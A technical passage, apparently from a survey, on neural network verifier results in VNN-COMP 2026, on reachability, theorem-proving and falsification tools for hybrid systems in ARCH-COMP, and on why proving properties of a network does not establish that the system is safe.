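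The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools used one with a GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses must therefore be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. On each benchmark the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. A negative total counts as zero.

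Ladner and colleagues report these results for the five leading tools:

| Tool | Regular score (of 2,400) | Queries solved (of 3,373) | Wrong answers | Extended score (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | did not enter |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 271.3 |

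Some answers were counted as wrong because the counterexample was missing or failed when the organisers ran it, so not all wrong answers are false proofs. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on a single benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have beaten PyRAT to third place by about one point.

### What the winner solved

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular queries, but that figure flatters the field. Nearly a third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, about two classifiers that sort sentences. One of them, for example, has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and nobody verifies that model. The verifier analyses only the small classifier behind it, which has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases).

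The individual benchmarks are more informative. This table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved + refuted, of total (2026) | Solved 2026 | Solved 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 + 47 of 186 | 100% | 100% |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 + 12 of 32 | 100% | 100% |
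| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 + 0 of 194 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 + 33 of 200 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 + 38 of 200 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 + 0 of 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 + 0 of 200 | 61.5% | 62.5% |
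| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 + 36 of 45 | 80.0% | 95.6% |

Small control networks are now routine to verify. Queries about the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

Today's tools can verify image classifiers with a few million parameters for very small perturbations. However, the percentages mostly describe images that are hard both to prove robust and to attack, rather than all images. α,β-CROWN's own team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, and left out images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. For the transformers, it also left out images on which an attack had succeeded.

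Vision transformers cut an image into patches and combine them with products and exponentials, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The two transformers in the benchmark have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unperturbed test images correctly. Even so, the winning tool left 77 of 200 queries undecided after 100 seconds each. The traffic-sign networks, which round weights or activations to ±1, are harder still to verify, and no tool proved any of their properties in either year.

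Progress since 2025 is hard to measure. Kaulen and colleagues report seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks that year, with α,β-CROWN first at 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and NNV. The scores only compare tools with one another, and the queries differ between years, so the jump on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect easier images. The winner made no progress on the transformers. Some of the other tools caught up. PyRAT, for example, went from 40 to 163 of the 194 queries in NN4Sys, although it also moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU.

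### Why parameter count is a poor measure

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers, yet four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 properties. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

The number of inputs matters more than the number of parameters. The largest TLLVerifyBench network has 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools solved every query, even though the input region covers all values from −2 to 2 for both inputs. With two inputs, a tool can feasibly cut the region into many small boxes.

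When a network has many inputs, the size of the input region largely determines whether tools can verify it. Some of the VGG-16 queries let a single pixel vary and fix all the others. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, moves a camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. A small region helps because it leaves most ReLU units stable.

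The benchmark ReluSplitter isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. To see how that is possible, take a unit whose sum $z$ always lies between 0 and 2. It is stable and passes on $z$. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)+1$$

also equals $z$, but both of its units are unstable. So two networks can behave identically and still differ in how hard they are to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, while PyRAT solved 78% and Bright 68%.

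Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make proofs easier, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. A wide network trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels timed out on 14.3% of the images, while one with the same architecture trained for eight levels timed out on only 1.3%, despite the larger input region. This may be partly because more images have counterexamples in the larger region, and an attack can find those quickly. Training for eight levels instead of two also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 85% to 58%.

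### Rounding errors and disputed counterexamples

Rounding can make a proof incorrect. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, because the format can represent only every eighth whole number in that range. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs.

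Rounding can also make a verifier's bounds slightly too tight, unless the tool rounds them outwards. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on a CPU, but they entered it on a GPU machine in 2026.

In 2025 the organisers noticed that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth on the specification. Under the strict rule, NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs for 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 queries had both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. With the tolerance, the organisers counted exactly 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

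Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance causes its own problems because it changes the property being checked. The small network described earlier, which computes $|x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, always outputs less than 1.0000005. But at $x=1$ the output is 1, only half a millionth below that limit. With a tolerance of a millionth, this input passes as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property loses 150 points.

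The 2026 rule is meant to avoid both problems. The input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that reported the counterexample earns 10 points and any tool that reported a proof loses 150. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but tools that reported a proof lose none.

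Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn full points. In a 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one property must have been both "proved" and "refuted", yet no tool lost points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and say that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

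### Proofs that nobody checks

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to submit any evidence. It earns its 10 points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, from IIT Gandhinagar, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports "unsat" if the estimate excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 the tool received credit for 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and had only two wrong answers in total.

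The vision transformer results are also difficult to interpret. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, got credit for all 200 proofs at about one second each, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, got credit for 123. That gap accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points α,β-CROWN dropped in the regular track. ACT's proofs may be correct, since the benchmark contains few images with known counterexamples, but this also means that few cases could expose a false proof. There is reason for caution, because on another benchmark, where eight properties were false, ACT found one counterexample and gave seven wrong answers. ACT does check for errors by comparing sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds. A run outside the bounds would reveal an error, but sampling can miss errors.

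There is a precedent on the same kind of network. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) disclose in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou, which came third that year, was unsound on vision transformers. Marabou passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report no violation on queries where one was expected. The competing α,β-CROWN team discovered the fault.

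A better test uses properties whose answers are known in advance. One benchmark turns logical formulas into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof does, so its designer knows which 50 of the 100 properties are false. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, instead hides counterexamples in larger networks, where standard attacks have trouble finding them. A tool with a soundness error may then claim to have proved a property that the benchmark's designers know is false.

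The 2025 edition of SoundnessBench had 50 queries, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. They earned points for these proofs under strict scoring but lost 150 points for each when the tolerance was applied. The 2026 edition had 60 queries. Five tools each proved 14 true properties, and α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck found only 39 counterexamples but gave no wrong answers, so it scored highest.

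### Vibecheck and independent checking

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. The two call the tool "vibe-coded", a term that usually means people direct the assistant but read little of the code. Vibecheck came second with no wrong answers, while their group's older tool, nnenum, which ran without a GPU, came 11th with 58 wrong answers.

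That record is evidence that Vibecheck is reliable, but it is stronger for counterexamples than for proofs. Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples in the regular track, and the organisers could check each one by running the network on it. Its 1,947 proofs depend on the code being correct. α,β-CROWN often reached the same verdict, but the two tools share several techniques, so they could share a mistake. A bug could also remain hidden because no benchmark triggers it. Marabou and other established tools have had errors too, so these problems are not limited to AI-written code, but an AI assistant can produce a plausible verifier much faster than people can review it.

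One solution is to check each proof instead of the program that found it. For the earlier query about whether the network for $|x|$ can reach 1.5, the proof could list the two cases $x\ge 0$ and $x\le 0$, each with the inequalities that contradict $y\ge 1.5$.

A separate checker must confirm that the cases cover all inputs, that the formulas match the network and that each case ends in a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions and does not need the verifier's search strategy or GPU code. The checker can be far smaller than a verifier, so people have a realistic chance of reviewing it. If Vibecheck produced such proofs, trust in its answers would depend much less on who or what wrote its code.

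Marabou's proof trees are of this kind, and NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking proofs. The main obstacle is still the size of the proofs. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "unsat" answers, but its organisers say this is a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof in exact fractions would not solve the rounding problem.

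## How do tools verify hybrid systems that contain no neural network?

Engineers were verifying hybrid systems such as thermostats, brakes and autopilots in the 1990s, well before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Their tools usually take as input a hybrid automaton, which divides the system's behaviour into modes. In each mode, the state follows its own differential equation, called the flow, and the system may stay in that mode only while a condition on the state, called the invariant, holds. A guard is a condition that permits a jump to another mode, and a reset changes some of the variables during the jump.

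A thermostat needs two modes. Let $x$ be the room temperature in degrees, with 0 degrees outside, and let $c$ be a clock that counts the hours since the heater last switched:

| Mode | Flow | Mode invariant | Guard for leaving | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | $x'=-0.1x,\ c'=1$ | $x\ge 18$ | $x\le 19$ | $c:=0$ |
| On | $x'=5-0.1x,\ c'=1$ | $x\le 22$ | $x\ge 21$ | $c:=0$ |

The heater may turn on once the room has cooled to 19 degrees, and it must turn on before the temperature drops below 18. The automaton therefore covers every thermostat that turns the heater on between 18 and 19 degrees.

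Suppose the heater must stay off for at least 50 minutes each time it switches off. The shortest off period is the time the room takes to cool from 21 to 19 degrees, which is $10\ln(21/19)$ hours, or 60 minutes and 3 seconds. So the property is true, and the question is how a tool can prove it.

### Constant rates

HyTech, from the 1990s, and PHAVer, from 2005, handle flows specified only by bounds on how fast each variable changes. For such flows they can compute reachable sets exactly, as polyhedra (sets with flat sides). The thermostat must be approximated because its cooling rate depends on the temperature. The approximation replaces the exact rate with bounds: between 18 and 22 degrees, the room loses 1.8 to 2.2 degrees per hour. With these bounds, a room that starts at 21 degrees or more is still above 19.1 after 50 minutes, so the heater cannot have come back on.

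This approximation would be too coarse for a limit of 57 minutes, since the temperature could change by 2.09 degrees in that time at 2.2 degrees per hour. PHAVer can split the mode at 20 degrees and use a maximum rate of 2.2 degrees per hour above that temperature and 2.0 below it. The shortest possible off period is then 57.3 minutes, which satisfies the limit.

The tool follows the set through the jumps until a round adds no new states. For the thermostat, this happens after one full cycle, and the proof then holds for all time. For other automata, the computation may never stop.

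Neither tool entered the 2026 ARCH-COMP, the competition whose neural network category includes the cruise control benchmark. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists BACH, SAT-Reach, StochasticBarrier.jl and XSpeed as the entrants for constant-rate systems, with 11 problems between them.

### One step of a linear system

For a plant with linear dynamics $x'=Ax$, where $x$ is now a list of variables and $A$ a matrix, there is a formula for the solution, $x(t)=e^{At}x(0)$. A reachability tool divides time into short steps of length $\delta$ and does the following:

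1. It multiplies the initial set by the matrix $e^{A\delta}$, which gives the set of states at the end of the step. For a zonotope this is exact.
2. It takes the convex hull of the two sets, meaning everything on a straight line between a point of one and a point of the other.
3. It enlarges the hull by a margin that it calculates from $A$, $\delta$ and the size of the initial set, because real trajectories are curved and can leave the hull.
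4. It multiplies the enlarged hull by $e^{A\delta}$ to cover the second step, again for the third, and so on.

For example, under the pure rotation $x'=-y$ and $y'=x$, the corner $(1,1)$ of the starting square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$ moves along a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. During a step of 45 degrees, its path bulges up to 0.11 beyond the straight line between its start and end points, so the margin has to be at least that large. For a step of one degree, a margin of 0.00006 is enough.

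### The wrapping effect

The shape of the set matters far more than the margin. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original square. If the tool stores that box and rotates it by another 45 degrees, the next box is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the last. A full turn takes eight steps, so the final box is $(\sqrt2)^8=16$ times as wide as the square, although every point of the square has returned to where it began.

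This is the wrapping effect, and shorter steps make it worse. With one-degree steps, the box grows by a factor of only $\cos 1^\circ+\sin 1^\circ\approx 1.0173$ per step, but after 360 steps it is about 480 times too wide.

A zonotope avoids the problem. The square has generators $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The tool rotates both, and after a full turn they return to their original values.

Some of the growth returns if an unknown disturbance can act on the plant at any time. Each step then adds generators to the zonotope, and the tool eventually has to enclose the set in a simpler one. According to the competition's report on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), CORA's developers allowed up to 20 generators per dimension for a car's powertrain and 800 for one version of a problem about a platoon of three vehicles.

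### Support functions and large linear systems

SpaceEx, which followed PHAVer in 2011, represents a set $S$ by its support function

$$\rho_S(d)=\max_{x\in S}\ d\cdot x,$$

which gives the extent of $S$ in the direction $d$. For a matrix $M$, the set $MS$ has the support function $\rho_{MS}(d)=\rho_S(M^{\top}d)$. The tool can therefore transform a direction instead of a set, and it only needs the directions that occur in the specification.

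That makes some very large systems tractable. In one of the competition's benchmarks, which divides a heated block into a grid, tools must find the highest temperature at the block's centre. CORA took about 20 minutes on the version with 125,000 grid points and as many variables. JuliaReach, an open-source tool written in Julia, took 53 minutes on an easier variant that considers only instants 0.02 time units apart and ignores the times between them. Neither solved the version with a million points, where storing $A$ in full would take eight terabytes.

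CORA and JuliaReach were the only entrants in the linear category. SpaceEx competed in 2021 but not in 2026. However, JuliaReach implements the same kind of support-function algorithm as SpaceEx, and a benchmark proposal listed by EasyChair still describes SpaceEx's file format as standard.

### Jumps

When the reachable set touches a guard, the tool intersects the two, applies the reset and continues in the new mode. The intersection of a zonotope with a guard is usually not a zonotope, so the tool must enclose it in another set. If the switch can happen at many times, the tool must either follow many sets separately or merge them into a larger one.

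A spacecraft benchmark shows the difference this makes. The craft approaches a target. If it aborts, it must drift without hitting the target until 300 minutes have passed. With the abort fixed at 120 minutes, JuliaReach took about 1 second and CORA took 11. When the abort could come at any moment in the first 240 minutes, CORA took 239 seconds and JuliaReach had no result.

JuliaReach did better on an electric car brake with a digital controller. Every 0.0001 s, the controller samples the brake's position and updates the current error and a running sum of past errors. The motor's voltage depends on both. The automaton represents each update as a reset, so 0.1 s of modeled time contains 1,001 resets. JuliaReach verified the simplest version in 0.1 seconds of computing time, while CORA took 23 seconds. JuliaReach has a special procedure for jumps that depend only on a clock, as these resets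 do.

These proofs cover only a fixed period. Althoff and colleagues describe one exception, the platoon whose vehicles lose communication at unpredictable times. CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1% and checked that all trajectories later returned to the enlarged set. Because the tool had already covered what follows from that set, the vehicles keep the required distance forever.

Much of the human work is choosing parameters. For six versions of a problem about a vibrating beam, JuliaReach's developers chose a different step size for each, from 7 millionths down to a billionth. To test the tools without such help, the competition's organisers also generate random problems on its server, so developers can't tune for them. CORA solved all six sizes of these, up to 5,000 variables, while JuliaReach solved none with more than 100.

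### One step with a Taylor model

Nonlinear plants usually have no formula like $e^{At}$. CORA can replace the dynamics with a linear approximation over each short step and add a bound on the error. Flow* and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error.

As an example, take an object that slows down through air drag, with speed

$$x'=-x^2,\qquad x(0)=x_0\in[0.9,1.1],$$

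and a step of length 0.1. The tool first computes a polynomial approximation without any guarantee, such as

$$p(t)=x_0-x_0^2\,t.$$

$x_0$ remains a symbol, so one polynomial covers all starting speeds. The tool then picks a candidate error interval $J$ and tries to prove that the true solution stays within $p(t)+J$ throughout the step.

For the proof it rewrites the differential equation as

$$x(t)=x_0-\int_0^t x(s)^2\,ds.$$

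Now substitute any function $p+j$, where $j$ takes values in $J$, into the right-hand side. The result is $p(t)$ plus

$$x_0^3t^2-\tfrac13x_0^4t^3-\int_0^t\big(2p(s)j(s)+j(s)^2\big)\,ds.$$

The first two terms together are between 0 and 0.0129. How large the integral can get depends on the guess:

- With $J=[-0.01,0.01]$, the integral is at most 0.0023 in size, so the whole expression is in $[-0.0023,\,0.0152]$. That is not inside $J$, and the check fails.
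- With $J=[-0.02,0.02]$, the integral is at most 0.0045 in size and the expression is in $[-0.0045,\,0.0174]$. That is inside $J$, and the check succeeds.

Success means that the right-hand side maps every function in the tube $p+J$ to a function in the same tube. By a fixed-point theorem, it must then map some function in the tube to itself. That function solves the differential equation, and since each $x_0$ has only one solution, the true solution lies in the tube. The tool can even keep the narrower interval $[-0.0045,\,0.0174]$.

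In the competition's report on nonlinear dynamics, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of check in JuliaReach. If the check fails, the tool enlarges the error interval or shortens the step. JuliaReach does these calculations in interval arithmetic, which also accounts for rounding errors.

At the end of the step, the speed is $x_0-0.1x_0^2$ plus the error interval. The next step starts from this expression rather than a box, so the tool keeps track of how the speed depends on $x_0$. The wrapping effect then acts mainly on the small error interval.

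In one of the 2026 problems, a car follows a planned path through traffic despite measurement errors and disturbances. JuliaReach verified it in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. But JuliaReach solved an easier version of the problem, because it can't represent disturbances that vary over time and assumed they were constant.

*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020) lists Flow\* among six tools for nonlinear systems. Flow\* did not enter that category in 2026, but CROWN-Reach uses it to analyse the plant in the neural network category, as Sasaki and colleagues explain.

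### Constraint solving over the real numbers

dReach takes a different route. It writes the existence of a violation as a formula, which states that there are an initial state, a sequence of at most $k$ jumps and a length of stay in each mode that together lead to an unsafe state. The solver dReal then searches for values that satisfy the formula.

For the thermostat, a violation would require

$$21\le x_0\le 22,\qquad 0\le t\le\tfrac56,\qquad x_1=x_0\,e^{-0.1t},\qquad x_1\le 19,$$

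where $x_0$ is the temperature when the heater goes off, $x_1$ the temperature when it comes back on, and $t$ the time between them in hours. dReal keeps an interval for each variable and uses the constraints to narrow it. The first three constraints imply $x_1\ge 19.32$, which contradicts the fourth, so no violation exists. On harder problems the narrowing stalls, and the solver then cuts an interval in half and continues with each part.

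dReach uses the δ-complete approach of Gao, Kong and colleagues, which can answer "δ-unsafe" for a system that is safe by a small margin. The thermostat has such a margin if the required off period is a full hour. The temperature is then at least 19.0016 degrees when the hour ends, so the property is still true, but with δ = 0.01 the solver may report "δ-unsafe". The user can choose a smaller δ and wait longer.

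Apart from δ, the user only has to set limits on time and on the number of jumps, $k$. The proof covers nothing beyond these limits, and the number of possible jump sequences can grow exponentially with $k$. dReach was not among the 2026 entrants for constant-rate, linear or nonlinear systems. DynIbex is the most similar tool in the nonlinear category because it combines interval constraints with guaranteed numerical integration.

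### Theorem proving

A proof for all time is often easier without computing any reachable set. For the rotating square, consider $x^2+y^2$. Its derivative is

$$2x\cdot(-y)+2y\cdot x=0,$$

so each point's distance from the origin never changes, and no point of the square ever gets further than $\sqrt2$ from the origin.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for arguments of this kind. Its language, differential dynamic logic, describes a hybrid system as a program that can contain differential equations. The formula $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$.

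Suppose that a car at position $x$ with speed $v$ must stop before a wall at position $m$. It can brake at rate $b$ or accelerate at rate $A$, and its controller decides at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The proof rests on the invariant

$$v^2\le 2b\,(m-x),$$

which expresses that there is still enough room to brake. While the car brakes, both sides change at the same rate, $-2bv$, so the inequality stays true. If the car accelerates, it must still have enough room at the next decision, which is the case if

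$$v^2+(A+b)(A\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon v)\le 2b\,(m-x).$$

At a speed of 10, with $A=2$, $b=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the controller may accelerate only if the wall is at least 25.4 away. In one second the car would travel 11 and reach a speed of 12, and it would then need another 14.4 to stop.

If the controller satisfies this condition, the invariant holds after every decision, and the car never hits the wall, however long it drives. The proof leaves $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ as symbols, so it covers every car of this type. Reachability tools generally need a number or at least an interval for each.

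The drawback is that somebody has to find the invariant. In the competition's report on theorem proving, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested KeYmaera X with different amounts of help. It proved 101 of 141 properties of nonlinear differential equations with proof scripts written for each problem, and 85 fully automatically, up from 59 a year earlier. It proved all eight larger case studies on trains, aircraft and robots with scripts, but only five automatically. KeYmaera X also relies on outside programs, Z3 and Wolfram's software, to settle inequalities between real numbers, so a mistake in either could invalidate a proof.

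A chemical reaction in the nonlinear category shows how much a good invariant can save. Three concentrations react at very different speeds, and their sum must stay at 1. The tools had to bound the sum after 40 s to within 0.00001. Geretti and colleagues report these results for the version with the greatest difference in speeds:

| Tool | Time (s) | Steps | Width of the bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
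| Ariadne | 594 | 123,675 | 0.0000038 |
| CORA | 310 | 25,960 | 0.0000083 |
| DynIbex | 6,432 | 147,066 | 0.0000076 |
| JuliaReach | 217 | 320,181 | 0.00000000065 |
| KeYmaera X | 0.2 | 326 (proof steps) | 0 |

The right-hand sides of the three differential equations add up to zero, so KeYmaera X could prove that the sum of the concentrations is constant. The proof doesn't depend on the reaction speeds and holds for all three versions of the problem. But it gives no bounds on the individual concentrations, which the reachability tools compute as part of their analysis.

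### Falsification

Breach and S-TaLiRo, two toolboxes from around 2010, search for violations by simulation. To guide the search, they measure how close a run came to violating the specification. For the cruise control requirement, this measure, the robustness, is

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 5}\big(D_{rel}(t)-1.4\,v_{ego}(t)-10\big).$$

If $\rho$ is negative, the run violates the requirement. The operator "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign. These rules give every formula of signal temporal logic a number, which an optimiser can try to make negative.

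*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini et al., 2026) describes the competition's falsification category. In one model, a car with an automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 s. A run that peaks at 110 has robustness 10, its margin below the limit, and one that peaks at 117 has robustness 3, so the search concentrates on throttle and brake signals like those of the second run.

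Robustness can also mislead when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. Another requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the robustness is the larger of two numbers. When the engine exceeds its limit by 100 revolutions per minute and the speed is 5 below its limit, the robustness is 100, and small changes in speed don't affect it. ForeSee, a tool built on Breach, addresses this problem by choosing which part of the formula to optimise instead of comparing the parts' values.

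Eight tools entered, and most had up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Five of the eight build on or use Breach or S-TaLiRo, though neither competed under its own name. One of the five is Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. The organisers named no winner. On the speed limit of 120, with throttle and brake constant for five seconds at a time, random search found no violation in ten attempts, while Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in five of ten. GLLMPro, which has the language model GPT-5 propose inputs, found a violation with its first simulation in all ten. The signals keep their original names in the prompt, so GPT-5 could easily guess full throttle and no brake, and it may have read about this old public benchmark. The guess is still useful, because random search missed the violation with 1,500 simulations per attempt.

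Falsification taklittle human work because the tools need only a model that runs, not its equations. They are also the only tools in this section that work unchanged on a system containing a neural network. One of the competition's models is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. No tool found a violation in that model, but this does not prove that none exists.

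Ψ-TaLiRo's Part-X mode estimates what share of all inputs violates the requirement. For one requirement on a chain of five cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten attempts, yet its reported upper bound for that share was 0.00 with 95% confidence. The share may be tiny, but it can't be zero, so a reported bound of zero does not rule out a violation.

### Why a neural network does not fit into the proof tools

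The brake controller computes its command with a linear formula, so a tool can compute the exact image of a zonotope under each update. A ReLU network in its place would make the update piecewise linear. A hybrid automaton could represent this with one mode for each combination of active and inactive units, but $n$ units can give up to $2^n$ modes. The cruise control network has 100 units. Few of its $2^{100}$ combinations may occur near any given state, but the tool would have to determine which ones at each of the 50 decisions.

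Symbolic tools have a similar difficulty because each unit in the network adds variables and a case distinction to the formula. The methods that KeYmaera X uses for real arithmetic can already be slow with a handful of variables. KeYmaera X users can instead leave the network out of the model and use conditions like the one for the accelerating car as a contract that the network must meet.

A tool can ignore the details of the network, compute a range for its output and treat the command as an unknown disturbance within that range. This is sound, but it can make the analysis too imprecise to be useful. For example, if the plant is $x'=u$, the control period is 0.5 s and the network computes $u=-x$ exactly, the state moves halfway to zero in each period, so after ten periods the interval $[-1,1]$ has shrunk to about a thousandth of its width.

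For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the exact range of the command $u$ is $[-1,1]$. A tool that uses only this range must allow for $x=1$ together with $u=1$, although the network never outputs $u=1$ when $x=1$. The tool's interval for $x$ grows to $[-1.5,1.5]$ after one period, and after ten periods it is 58 times as wide as at the start. If the computed range of $u$ is also twice as wide as the exact range, as it is when plain interval arithmetic is applied to the small network that computes $|x|$, the interval for $x$ is 1,024 times as wide after ten periods.

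Clavière and colleagues say that classical reachability methods do not carry over directly to systems with neural networks because the relation between a network's inputs and outputs is hard to describe. The extensions of CORA, JuliaReach and Flow* to networks therefore have to pass on how the command depends on the state, as well as the command's range.

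## Why does a proof about the network not show that the system is safe?

Analysing a network together with its plant is harder than analysing either one alone, so it would be convenient if a proof about the network were enough. Clavière and colleagues argue that it isn't. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, take a similar view, mainly with self-driving cars in mind. With some support from other work on autonomous systems, the argument has four premises:

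1. Engineers can rarely turn a requirement on the system into a complete specification of the network.
2. The properties that they can state for the network, such as local robustness, are not sufficient for the system to be safe.
3. Those properties are not necessary for safety either.
4. Safety depends on dynamics, timing and accumulated error, and the network's input-output function contains none of these.

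### Two braking networks

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it by 8 m/s². It needs $30^2/(2\cdot 8)=56.25$ m to stop. Once per control period, a network reads the car's speed and the gap to the obstacle, then commands either full braking or no braking. Without braking, the car keeps its speed. Assume for now that the brakes respond instantly.

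Network A brakes whenever the gap is below 20 m and does nothing earlier. A verifier can prove the property "if the gap is below 20 m, brake" for every speed. The car still hits the obstacle at 24 m/s or more, because it cannot stop within 20 m.

Network B brakes from 60 m onwards, but its training left it with a flaw. It fails to brake when the gap is below 20 m and the speed is above 25 m/s. B therefore violates the property that A satisfies, and a verifier might report a gap of 15 m at 28 m/s as a counterexample. With a control period of 0.1 s, the car still stops in time. It travels 3 m between readings, so B starts braking with more than 57 m left, and the car stops with at least 0.75 m to spare. Its speed drops to 25 m/s while the gap is still more than 39 m, so the car never reaches the conditions in which B fails to brake.

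Now change the control period to 0.2 s and nothing else. The car travels 6 m between readings, and B may start braking with barely more than 54 m left. The car then hits the obstacle at almost 6 m/s. Some runs still end well, namely those in which a reading happens to fall between 56.25 and 60 m, but the claim that the car is safe from every starting position is false. The hole plays no part in these crashes, because the speed again drops below 25 m/s long before the gap reaches 20 m. If engineers repaired the hole, B would crash exactly as before:

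| Network | "Brake below 20 m" | Loop with 0.1 s | Loop with 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | proved | crashes | crashes |
| B | refuted | stops in time | crashes from some positions |
| B with the hole repaired | proved | stops in time | crashes from some positions |

### Writing down what the network should do

Aircraft developers normally work from the top down. Under the standard ARP-4754A, they refine the requirements on the whole system into a specification for each item, and under DO-178C they show that each software item meets its specification. Clavière and colleagues see two obstacles to doing this with a network. First, its expected behaviour is usually defined by example data, which give the right answer at separate points but not between them. Second, even if someone writes a complete specification, training does not guarantee that the network meets it exactly, so a proof of compliance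 may fail.

A network can fit the data for the braking task and still be unsafe. Suppose the data contains two examples at 30 m/s, with "no braking" as the right answer at 70 m and "full braking" at 50 m. A network that starts braking at 60 m fits both examples, but so does one that starts at 52 m, which is too late for the car to stop. More examples would narrow this interval, but with a dozen inputs instead of two, there are far more gaps between examples to fill.

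Perception is harder still. If a network has to imitate human perception, Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write, since nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Yet the requirement on an emergency braking system as a whole fits on one line:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{car is moving}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{distance to any obstacle}>\Delta\big),$$

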